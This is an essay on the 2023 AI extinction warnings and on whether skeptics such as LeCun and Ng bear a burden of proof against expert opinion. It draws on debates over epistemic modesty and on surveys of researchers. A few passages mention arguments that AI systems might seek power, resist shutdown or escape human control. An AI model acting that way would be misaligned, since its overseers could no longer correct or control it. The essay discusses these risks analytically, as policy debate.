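# The 2023 AI extinction warnings and the burden of proof on skeptics

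## What is a burden of proof, and when does a dissenter carry it?

AI existential risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of human control over the future. For years, people who took this risk seriously had to explain why, if the danger was real, so few leading AI researchers worried about it. In 2023, several of the most eminent of those researchers announced that they did worry. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, remained unpersuaded, and people now ask them why they disagree with the experts.

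The best-known of the announcements is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (the CAIS statement), published on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning. The heads of three leading laboratories also signed: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement gives no probability or date for extinction and does not explain how it would happen.

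The Center for AI Safety explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that others know it, and so on. A researcher who had kept quiet for fear of looking foolish could now see that Hinton did not think the worry foolish, and that colleagues saw this too. That changes who looks odd, but someone can look odd without owing an argument, and it is easy to confuse the two.

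### Three burdens and a cost

In argument, a burden of proof is the duty to give reasons for a claim when someone challenges it. Debate Central, a guide for student debaters, gives the rule as "what one asserts, one must prove". Suppose a doctor tells a patient that she has epilepsy, and she does not believe it. If she asks for reasons, the doctor must give them. The patient takes on a burden too if she asserts something of her own, such as that she merely fainted. She has much less to defend if she says only that she is not convinced.

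Now suppose two more neurologists look at the recordings and agree with the first. The patient then has a burden of dissent, the duty of someone who disagrees with experts to explain why they are wrong. Even if she has claimed nothing new, she has to explain why three people who know more than she does reached the opposite view from the same evidence.

What anyone may do about the diagnosis is a separate question. In policy, the burden of proof is the duty to show that something is dangerous before the authorities restrict it, or that it is safe before they allow it. When doctors propose treatment, they carry the burden, because they need the patient's consent and she can refuse the drugs without proving anything. The office that issues driving licences may well put the burden on her and keep her off the road until she can show a year without seizures. The evidence and the experts are the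 same in both cases, but the burden falls differently because different people get hurt if the decision is wrong.

Her family may think her a crank. Their disapproval can hurt her badly, but it doesn't place her under a duty. She might give excellent reasons without changing their minds, or they might change their minds overnight, without anyone having given a reason, because someone they admire turns out to doubt the same kind of diagnosis. Similarly, a change in which beliefs about AI are respectable immediately changes who risks this kind of disrespect, but it takes an argument to establish whether it also shifts any of the burdens.

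### Presumption

One side has to carry the burden of proof before anyone has argued. The usual account of which side does so goes back to *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828) by Richard Whately, later Archbishop of Dublin. Whately called a presumption a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that an existing position stands until an opponent brings a sufficient reason against it. The opponent therefore carries the burden of proof. The presumption settles only who must argue first, and a position can have it without being right or even probably right.

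Presumptions can also conflict. Whately imagined a man who proposes to lift an existing restriction. His opponents tell him that there is a presumption against every change, so he must give his reasons. He may fairly reply with another presumption, that every restriction is in itself an evil, so those who want to keep this one must show that it prevents a greater evil. This returns the burden to his opponents before either side has offered any facts about the restriction. Both sides can argue this way about AI. Opponents of regulation can say that new rules are both a change and a restriction, while their critics can say that the technology is the change that needs defending.

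Whately asked for something more definite from people who denied that Christianity came from God. In a passage that Historical Apologetics reproduces, he argued that because the religion exists, those who reject the divine explanation must suggest "some probable way in which it may have arisen", though they need not prove that it arose that way. Applied to AI, this demand is fairly mild. A skeptic (someone who holds that the risk is negligible, or that the case for it is too weak to act on) would have to give a plausible account of why Hinton, Bengio and the others signed, such as a shared mistake or a commercial interest, but would not have to prove it. The result depends, however, on who decides what is plausible. Whately thought that unbelievers had failed his test for 1,800 years, and they would presumably have disagreed.

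### Deferring to the experts, and declining to

Presumption governs the order of speaking, but not what a listener should believe or whether she should give expert opinion more weight than her own reading of the arguments. Epistemic modesty is the policy of giving expert opinion more weight. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues for a strong version, in which people should, on virtually every question, give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other person equally well placed to judge.

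His argument begins with two such people, Adam and Beatrice, who have the same information about whether a certain tree is an oak. Adam puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. Oliver, who knows nothing about the tree, should say 0.6, because he has no reason to prefer either of them and over thousands of such disputes he would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by siding with one. Adam and Beatrice know as much about their own reliability as Oliver does, so they should also move to 0.6. Adam shouldn't then go back up because he finds the shape of the leaves convincing, since his 0.8 already took the leaves into account and he would be counting them twice.

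The case gets stronger as the number of people grows. When *n* people guess independently and their guesses scatter around the truth, the expected error of the average is that of a single guess divided by √*n*, so averaging a hundred guesses cuts the expected error to a tenth. Independence matters a great deal here, and Lewis largely discounts the number of people who believe in God because they did not reach the belief separately. If the other people are experts, he sees little point in a layperson averaging their own guess with the experts' view, because the guess would not improve it.

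In practice, one looks for the people most likely to know the answer and believes them if they agree. If they don't, one has little confidence in any answer. Anyone who wants to disagree with the experts carries the burden of dissent in its heaviest form and must answer the question "How are you better?" Lewis thinks very few people have a good reply. Pointing to the experts' bias or bad predictions is not enough. The dissenter must have less of that bias or a better record, and this advantage must outweigh everything the experts know that the dissenter does not. Even then, another group of well-informed people without the same fault may also think the dissenter is wrong.

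Lewis still wants dissenters to speak up, because if everyone simply deferred, nobody would ever discover the experts' mistakes. Adam can say that his own judgment puts the probability at 0.8, and argue for that figure in public, while conceding that all things considered it is 0.6. Lewis admits it is awkward that most epistemologists reject modesty as strong as his, since by his own rule he should then perhaps give it up. One commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation* called this a paradox. Lewis proposes to be modest about everything except modesty, and grants that this is inelegant.

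In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) attacks the whole approach. His clearest example of it comes from the programmer Hal Finney, who wanted people to "demand a high degree of justification for departing from the majority view". This is the burden of dissent, applied to disagreement with most of mankind rather than with experts. Yudkowsky replies that the deference a group deserves depends on what happens when somebody spots its errors. He defers completely to the market on the relative prices of large companies' shares, because anyone who found a systematic error of one per cent could make a billion dollars by trading on it, and those trades would correct the price.

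Yudkowsky had come to believe, from reading economists' blogs, that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and no outsider could profit by correcting the policy, so an expensive and visible mistake could last for years. After new leadership began creating money on a large scale, real growth was 2.3%, whereas output had been falling before. Yudkowsky concedes that he picked the example to suit his case, and that Nobel laureates had made the same criticism before him. One reader, in *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, found his general claim (that people should judge case by case whether they can do better than the experts) fairly obvious and had never encountered the extreme modesty it opposes, though Lewis's position comes close to it.

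In his replies to readers, Lewis reduced the dispute to two claims, both of which Yudkowsky needs. The first is that there are many subjects on which the supposed experts do badly enough for a sensible outsider to do better, and the second is that the outsider can tell which subjects those are. On the second, Lewis looked at the record of people with a reputation as correct contrarians (people who reject what most of a stated group of relevant experts believe) and judged that they were right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. He thought the Japanese case was weak evidence, since Yudkowsky had taken the argument from a recognised authority. He did credit the circle around Yudkowsky with one big win, on AI.

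Yudkowsky has a good objection to deferring to the majority. Most people believe in God, so someone who defers consistently should apparently believe too. If he replies that only scientists' opinions should count on this question, he has used his own judgment to choose whom to defer to, and it is hard to see why he may not use it elsewhere.

### What a change of expert opinion does

Suppose that nine out of ten experts think the danger from AI is negligible, and that within a year six of those nine come to think it serious. On Lewis's view, this change of opinion shifts the burden of dissent even without a new argument. A layman who read nothing during the year should revise his estimate of the danger, and a skeptic who reasoned well in January must explain by December why seven out of ten experts are mistaken.

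Yudkowsky thinks the events of the same year settle much less. He would want to know what changed their minds, and whether the field rewards people for being right on such a question. Nobody is rewarded for correctly forecasting human extinction. If the six were persuaded by arguments that the skeptic had already answered, she has nothing further to answer. Believers, those who think the risk is serious enough to deserve priority, once discounted expert opinion in the same way that a skeptic might now discount Hinton's. Yudkowsky recalls that before 2015 almost nobody in academia worked on how to make advanced AI safe, and asks whether he should have inferred that there was no useful work to do.

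Even on the modest view, the burden shifts automatically only if it is clear who the experts are. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, by a doctoral student working on the question, describes trying to defer and finding it difficult. AI safety researchers know the arguments best, but they went into the field because they were worried. AI researchers in general did not select themselves this way, but many who dismiss the danger have plainly not considered the arguments for it. Where the relevant experts are divided, Lewis's rule is to have little confidence in any answer, so the burden falls on everyone who is confident, including those who are sure of catastrophe. The student therefore wants any argument, from either side, to come with an explanation of why the opposing experts have not properly considered it.

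### Grades of skepticism

How much a skeptic has to explain also depends on what he claims. Dismissal, the view that the probability is close to zero, is the most open to challenge. Lewis's reasons for his own probabilities on five disputed claims show what it takes to bring a modest person that low. He describes himself as "pretty Atheist" but puts the existence of God at about 0.1, because some very able and well-informed people believe in it. He goes down to one in 100,000 for cold fusion and one in a million for extrasensory perception, where scientists are nearly unanimous and the enthusiasts have a poor record. A modest person could hardly give AI existential risk a similarly low probability when Hinton and Bengio disagree. Someone who does so anyway needs an argument strong enough to outweigh their judgment, for instance that machines of the necessary kind are impossible, or that people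 will easily keep control of them.

A skeptic who gives a low probability of extinction also has to explain why reducing the risk should not be a priority. Even a one per cent chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and someone who holds that estimate could consistently sign the CAIS statement, which calls for making risk reduction a priority without giving a probability. The skeptic might argue that nobody can do anything useful yet, or that the same effort would save more lives elsewhere.

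Some skeptics decline to estimate the risk at all, because they think a unique event with no accepted theory behind it gives no basis for a figure. They need to show only that nobody is entitled to much confidence about the danger, not that the worried experts are wrong. But they cannot conclude that the risk is negligible just because no one has shown that it is large. That is the argument from ignorance, one of the fallacies Walton examines in *Burden of Proof*. They also have to decide what to do. The student who "really" does not know still gives a 5% to 95% chance that AI reaches human level at the tasks that matter within 10 to 40 years, and a 0.1% to 95% chance that permanent catastrophe follows if it does. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives a range of about 0.005% to 90%. A person with that range who acts as though the answer were 0.005% has made an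 estimate and must give reasons for it.

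## Who had to justify themselves before 2023?

Before 2023, the burden of proof fell on people who believed AI was dangerous, and whenever they met it, skeptics asked for more evidence. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had followed the subject since about 2007, described this in the May 2015 Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. At first people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed it. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said they were worried, people replied that businessmen and physicists might believe such things, but the people who built AI did not. Journalists supported this reply with interviews, but Alexander complained that they kept quoting the same few researchers, especially Ng and LeCun, and never mentioned that others disagreed.

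### Expert opinion as an argument against believers

Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave his best-known interview on the subject in February 2015, for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. The reporter contrasts him with Musk and Hawking, who did not know the technology intimately. Ng saw no path from the software he worked on to software that would "turn evil". He said he did not work on preventing it for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He argued that people may one day die of pollution there, but that nobody can do anything productive about it now. He repeated the comparison at a conference a year later, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

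Ng allowed that an AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and said he didn't know which. When the reporter asked about the next forty years, Ng replied that translation programs had processed more English and Chinese than any human could read in a lifetime and still translated worse, so human-level AI would need significantly different ideas. The reporter remarked that this did not answer the question. The translation example was good evidence that something was missing in 2015, but it did not show how long researchers would take to find it. The comparison with Mars works only if they would take a very long time.

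Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to measure expert opinion with a survey instead of interviews. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI, the main American association for AI research, sent out the anonymous survey on his behalf in March 2016. It went to 193 AAAI fellows, researchers honoured for significant work, usually sustained over at least ten years. In the survey's only question, Etzioni quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when the fellows thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied, or 41%.

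| Answer | Share of the 80 replies |
|---|---|
| Never | 25% |
| Over 25 years from now | 67.5% |
| Between 10 and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| Within a decade | none |

Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline that said the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He counted 92.5% of the fellows as agreeing with him. This included those who answered "never" and those who thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away, which he considered beyond the foreseeable horizon.

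The magazine then printed *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. They objected that Etzioni had asked about dates, not about whether AI threatened humanity. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted one of the most prominent people warning of the danger as someone who saw none. They wrote that by the same logic we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom had asked about harm in his survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

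Dafoe and Russell are right about the inference, since a machine can be dangerous whether it arrives in 2030 or 2130. Etzioni's data could at most have supported a point about urgency, and his categories were too coarse even for that. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 would have ticked the same box as one who expected it in 2400. Bostrom's figure also has a weakness, because "bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction. In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he defended the use of data, but he did not address the objection about timing. He later proposed warning signs that advanced AI was close, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors, which a reader summarised in *New article from Oren Etzioni*.

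Dafoe and Russell also recalled that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. This one example doesn't show how often eminent scientists wrongly dismiss what is possible. In AI, they had often made the opposite mistake and promised far too much.

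The psychologist Steven Pinker relied on that kind of record. In an excerpt from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Popular Science's *Digital doomsayers have told us to fear robots* (2018), he puts AI that will "turn us into raw materials" in a list of exotic new fears, next to engulfing nanobots and Bulgarian teenagers who brew a genocidal virus. Pessimists who have to admit that life keeps getting better, he writes, fall back on a coming catastrophe. He also had an argument about the machines themselves, that intelligence does not bring with it any wish to dominate. Émile Torres, who then published as Phil Torres and had worked on existential threats for years, went through part of the chapter in *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's chapter* and accused Pinker of misquoting sources and cherry-picking data. (Pinker answered a later attack by Torres in Why Evolution Is True's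 *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019).)

A history of failed prophecies is a reason to be suspicious of a new one, but it can't settle whether the new one is true. Pinker's own list includes four older fears that came before the exotic ones. One of them is nuclear war, which has not happened but which hardly anybody considers imaginary.

### How believers met the demand

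Alexander answered the demand for real experts with a list of researchers. Each had to be a full professor with many highly cited papers or a respected scientist in industry, and had to have made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligence or about its early arrival. He found ten living people who qualified, including Russell, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. He added Alan Turing, who had expected machines eventually "to take control", and Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good.

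Not everyone on the list was a believer, because an early date was enough to qualify. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that robots would supplant humanity and was happy about it. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision, said little about whether the consequences would be good or bad, except that he was not one of the great optimists. Ten names cannot establish what most researchers thought, but Alexander was replying to people who said that *no* real expert worried, and a few counterexamples are enough to refute that claim.

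Alexander's readers then raised the standard of proof again. One compared the ten to astrophysicists who believe in microbes on Mars, arguing that people who find an idea exciting are more likely to enter the field. Alexander replied that people could distrust AI researchers as biased as long as they did not also distrust everyone else as ignorant, because "otherwise you've successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another reader saw no contradiction, as both groups might be untrustworthy for different reasons. That is correct, but if nobody is an expert on superintelligence, skeptics cannot cite Ng's authority against Musk either.

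Alexander also doubted that there were two camps. He called LeCun probably the most vocal skeptic, yet LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it" and design precautions. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom journalists also liked to quote for reassurance, thought the stakes were high enough to justify some work even if the chance was small. The believers were not asking for a ban on research, and some expected human-level AI later than the average researcher did. Skeptics and believers still disagreed about when to start preparing. Alexander conceded that this disagreement was serious, because it depends on whether AI could improve so fast after reaching human level that nobody would have time to react. He saw less evidence than he would have liked that most AI researchers had considered this possibility.

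Aryeh Englander, the doctoral student who wrote *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, considered admissions like LeCun's among the best evidence available. His opinion of the arguments kept changing with whatever he had read last, so he looked for signs of what qualified people thought after considering the other side. He gave most weight to those who disagreed with their own associates. If someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, agreed with Yudkowsky, that would hardly sway him. But he noticed that many skeptics implicitly conceded a lot of what believers claimed, and he says this is a large part of why his upper estimates were so high.

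Treating testimony this way is sensible, because bias does not easily explain an admission that helps the other side. But the admission supports only what the skeptic actually conceded. LeCun granted that precautions were worth designing, which he could do without thinking the danger at all likely. Still, the appeal to experts never supported as much as skeptics wanted it to, since Englander deferred to experts as conscientiously as anyone could and ended up with his very wide range.

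### What the silence meant

Most AI researchers were neither on Alexander's list nor in the newspapers. They didn't discuss the matter, so it was natural to assume they had looked into it and found no cause for concern. In *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 essay in New Scientist, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger recalls that he had known the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown since before the deep-learning boom began in 2012. But he figured that researchers "must have good reasons not to be worried".

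After ten years in the field, Krueger concluded that AI researchers dismissed worries about human-level AI for mostly cultural and historical reasons. AI had gone through several cycles of hype and disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence and worked on narrower tasks such as driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers called them ignorant and their worries science fiction, although in Krueger's experience the researchers often did not know the arguments.

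Bengio read and evaluated a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book on keeping control of AI, before it was published. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that he understood the argument intellectually but went on with his research, "somehow looking the other way". He says his reasons were common in the field. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that society would enjoy many benefits long before then. The systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat, and he thought dangerous ones would probably be so different that nobody could yet design safeguards for them. He was glad that some people studied safety, but he left that work to them.

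ChatGPT changed his mind, though not immediately. At first he looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it handled language, and when GPT-4 came out he saw clear progress in reasoning, which he had expected to require new ideas. As far as he could tell, its makers had mainly used more computing power and longer training or more and better data. He had also spent over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. He moved his forecast for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He was also struck by Hinton's point that digital machines can share what they learn vastly faster than people can, so a machine that worked on the principles of human intelligence would soon surpass humans. After reading more about safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to make such a machine controllable.

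Bengio thinks psychology explains much of the delay, because it is painful to consider that one's life's work may be destructive, and people find comfort in reassuring arguments. He may well be right, but his change of mind also has a simpler explanation. In 2019 he accepted much the same premise as Ng, that the danger was remote, and in 2023 he gave it up because of what he saw. If that explains it, he had not stayed silent earlier because he thought Russell's argument failed. Converts tend to judge their former selves harshly, and Bengio warns that biases probably still affect his thinking.

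### Did researchers misjudge their colleagues?

Some of the quiet researchers may have been worried all along. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Russell reported that senior people who had never shown any concern in public privately thought the field must take the issue very seriously. If there were many of them, this may have been a case of pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view that each wrongly thinks is rare. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley demonstrated something similar in the 1960s by letting smoke into a room where a student was filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. A student in the second group takes the actors' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong, much as Krueger took his colleagues' silence. Grace (2021) paraphrases, and then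 disputes, Yudkowsky's prediction that no development in AI would ever make alarm about it socially acceptable.

One survey allows a direct test because it covered both what researchers thought and what they expected their colleagues to think. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, between May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT was released. They analysed answers from 327 people who had at least two recent publications with the field's main association, about 5% of all who qualified. One statement was that it is "plausible" that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents agreed or disagreed, strongly or weakly, and then guessed what share of the field would agree,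 choosing among five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%.

Of those who took a side, 36% agreed. The average guess was 37%.

Researchers who thought AI could cause a catastrophe had far more company than the newspapers suggested, but their colleagues seem to have known it. The survey found gaps between expected and actual agreement on other questions, but no comparable gap on catastrophe. Respondents expected 47% of their colleagues to agree that bigger versions of existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. They expected 57% to agree that AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution had, and 73% did.

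The average could still mask a small underestimate. Michael and colleagues point out that people who have no idea tend to guess near 50%. If some respondents did that here, the rest must have averaged below 37%, which is a little too low. The sample also has problems, since 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of the association's members, and many had come to the survey through Twitter.

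It is also hard to say what the 36% meant by agreeing, so they can't all be counted as believers. Some respondents complained that "all-out nuclear war" was too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Others read the statement broadly. In *Survey of NLP Researchers*, one of the organisers mentions people who had in mind a system that malfunctions in unfamiliar conditions and sets off weapons, which is very different from a machine that escapes human control. "Plausible" might mean a one per cent chance to one reader and "not impossible" to another. And 32% of those who expected NLP to do good on balance also thought a catastrophe plausible, so respondents could agree without thinking the field harmful overall.

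A survey from 2022 also can't show what researchers thought of each other's views in 2015, when Ng gave his interview. But by 2022, mistaken ideas about colleagues' opinions explained little of the public silence in this part of AI. A researcher can know that a third of the field shares a worry and still not want to be the one who raises it. A researcher can also think a catastrophe is plausible but, like Bengio, have other work to do.

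## What changed in 2023, and did it last?

Early in 2023, people who worried about AI existential risk were often still nervous about saying so. Someone tried to reassure them that spring in a forum post, *The Overton Window widens*, after spending about an hour collecting articles on the danger from the New York Times, Time, Vox and other outlets. The belief, the post concluded, was no longer as weird as they feared. (The Overton window is the range of opinions that a politician can safely hold in public. Joseph Overton, a policy analyst at a think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the 1990s.)

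Some of the warnings in the collection were years old. Stephen Hawking's dated from 2014, and leaders of major laboratories had already called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". These people had mostly spoken individually, but over ten weeks in the spring of 2023, a large number of people began issuing warnings jointly.

### From the pause letter to the CAIS statement

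The change began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. A week later Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio also signed, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) put the total above 30,000 by September. It later reached 31,810, so relatively few people signed after the first six months.

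The letter's many signatures seemed to support those who warned of extinction, but it is hard to tell how many signers shared that fear. Its questions cover propaganda and lost jobs before nonhuman minds that might "replace us", so someone who cared only about unemployment could sign it in good conscience. Members of the public could also sign. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, whose work the letter proposed to interrupt, had not commented when Fortune reported on it.

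At the end of March, the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy raised the subject at the White House, quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute as saying that without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die". The Independent's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* reports that the press secretary and several other people in the room chuckled. "It sounds crazy, but is it?" Doocy asked. She answered that the administration had had a comprehensive blueprint in place since October, referring to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reports her saying that it dealt with matters such as safety and civil rights.

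Geoffrey Hinton left Google in early May. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or further. In 2022, as Google and OpenAI built much larger systems, he began to suspect that what went on inside them was in some ways better than what goes on in a brain. "I have suddenly switched my views," he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), adding that he now thought the machines were very close to human intelligence and would go far beyond it. Two days after the news of his departure, he told a conference that he was "sounding the alarm" (MIT Sloan).

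Hinton said he left Google so that he could talk about the danger of AI without having to consider how it affected the company. He said he did not leave to attack Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. He also said that part of him now regretted his life's work. He had already told an interviewer in March that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, but his resignation drew much more attention. Skeptics could not say that he lacked expertise in AI, as they had said of Musk and Hawking, because he had helped invent the methods behind the new chatbots.

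The CAIS statement followed on 30 May, with signatories chosen for their authority. Hayward's *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (2023) put their number at more than 350, roughly one for every ninety people who eventually signed the pause letter. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that the signatories included both authors of the standard textbook on AI, two authors of the standard textbook on deep learning and one author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Students who had learned AI in the usual way had therefore probably learned it from people on the list. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom journalists had once often quoted for reassurance about AI, also signed. The release noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

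The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement. The newsletter post *Extinction risk* identified this as the difference from the pause letter, but also observed that few chief executives were volunteering to slow down. The statement did not ask them to, so they could agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority and still train their next model, whereas signing the pause letter would have committed them to stopping.

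### Saying what one already thought

The Center for AI Safety hoped to make it common knowledge that experts were worried, which takes more than each expert knowing that the others are. Suppose three colleagues, Anna, Ben and Clara, each put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. None of them wants to look foolish, so each will speak only if they expect the other two to join in. Anna may know that Ben and Clara are worried. But if she doubts that Ben knows Clara is worried, she can't count on him to speak, so she keeps quiet, and the others reason the same way.

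Now all three names appear on one public list. Anna can see that Ben can see Clara's name, and that both can see hers. All three start talking about the danger, though each still thinks the chance is 5%. A journalist who counts public warnings will find that the number has gone from zero to three, but would be wrong to conclude that three people changed their minds.

This is also why the 2022 survey of NLP researchers does not refute the Center's account. Those researchers knew what their colleagues thought, but the survey did not test whether they believed their colleagues knew it too, or how they expected a department head or reporter to judge someone who said it aloud.

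Signing the CAIS statement did not necessarily mean that someone had changed their mind. In an essay in spring 2023, Bill Gates granted that AI might run out of control, but wrote that the problem was "no more urgent today" than before the recent advances. Two months later he signed the statement. He may have become more worried in between, but he could also have held both views at once, since a danger can deserve to be a global priority without being more urgent than it was a year earlier. Hinton and Bengio did change their minds and said so, but for most of the other signatories the list shows only what they were now willing to say.

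The day after the statement came out, a reporter asked about it at the White House. John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, had already answered questions on Ukraine, North Korea, Nicaragua and the Chagos Islands. He replied that there was both promise and peril, and that "we're taking this extremely seriously". The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records no laughter after this question, though it does record some later, about the debt limit.

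The comparison with March slightly overstates the statement's effect. Doocy had asked, theatrically, about one man's claim that everybody would die, while Kirby's questioner cited a group of experts who said that extinction was possible. Kirby also never used the word "extinction". Still, officials found the possibility of human extinction funny in March but not when it came up again in the same room about nine weeks later.

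The British government had taken up the subject before the CAIS statement appeared. On 24 May Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). All three signed the statement, which was published six days later. It gave Sunak something he could quote, though he had already heard their views at the meeting.

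### How long people paid attention

Google searches for existential risk from AI rose quickly in the spring of 2023 and fell back towards their usual level later in the year. Meanwhile, critics complained that talk of extinction was crowding out the harms AI was already doing, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. As a rough check, the table gives two figures on searches for each of several topics connected with those harms. Both are in standard deviations, which measure how much searches for a topic normally fluctuate. The first is the estimated effect on searches for the topic when searches about existential risk rise by one standard deviation, after allowing for general interest in AI. The second is the change in searches for the topic from the months just after ChatGPT's launch to the months after the spring's alarm.

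| Search topic | Estimated effect | Change in interest |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Copyright has the largest negative estimate, yet interest in it grew the most, so something else must have increased it. The estimates for bias and weapons are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The calculation also assumes that nothing except interest in AI affects both kinds of search, which is surely false.

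However, funding and follower counts also gave no sign by the end of 2023 that the extinction warnings were taking money or attention away from those who focus on AI's present harms. Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, two prominent industry critics with that focus, gained Twitter followers faster during and after the alarm than before it. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group had been $0.57 million over five years, about a quarter as much per year.

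The fall in searches is weak evidence that the warnings had lost their effect, because people search for what is new to them. Once a researcher knows that Hinton is worried and that her colleagues know it too, she has no reason to look it up again, and she can go on mentioning the danger without embarrassment. The later statements of people in positions of responsibility are better evidence of whether the change lasted.

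### Bletchley

After the CAIS statement, Sunak said he was "looking very carefully" at the risk of extinction, STV News reported in *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He gave his fullest account of that risk in October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), where he read the statement out word for word. He described losing control of AI altogether as among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and said that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act, because the consequences would be incredibly serious and so many of the biggest developers were themselves giving warning.

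Sunak did not try to settle which experts were right. It was enough for him that the people building the technology took the danger seriously, and before 2023 no prime minister could have cited a joint statement in which they did so. How much weight their view deserves as evidence is a separate question. He promised research and testing by a new AI Safety Institute, and said that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

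A week later his government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They wrote that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". This harm could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what people want.

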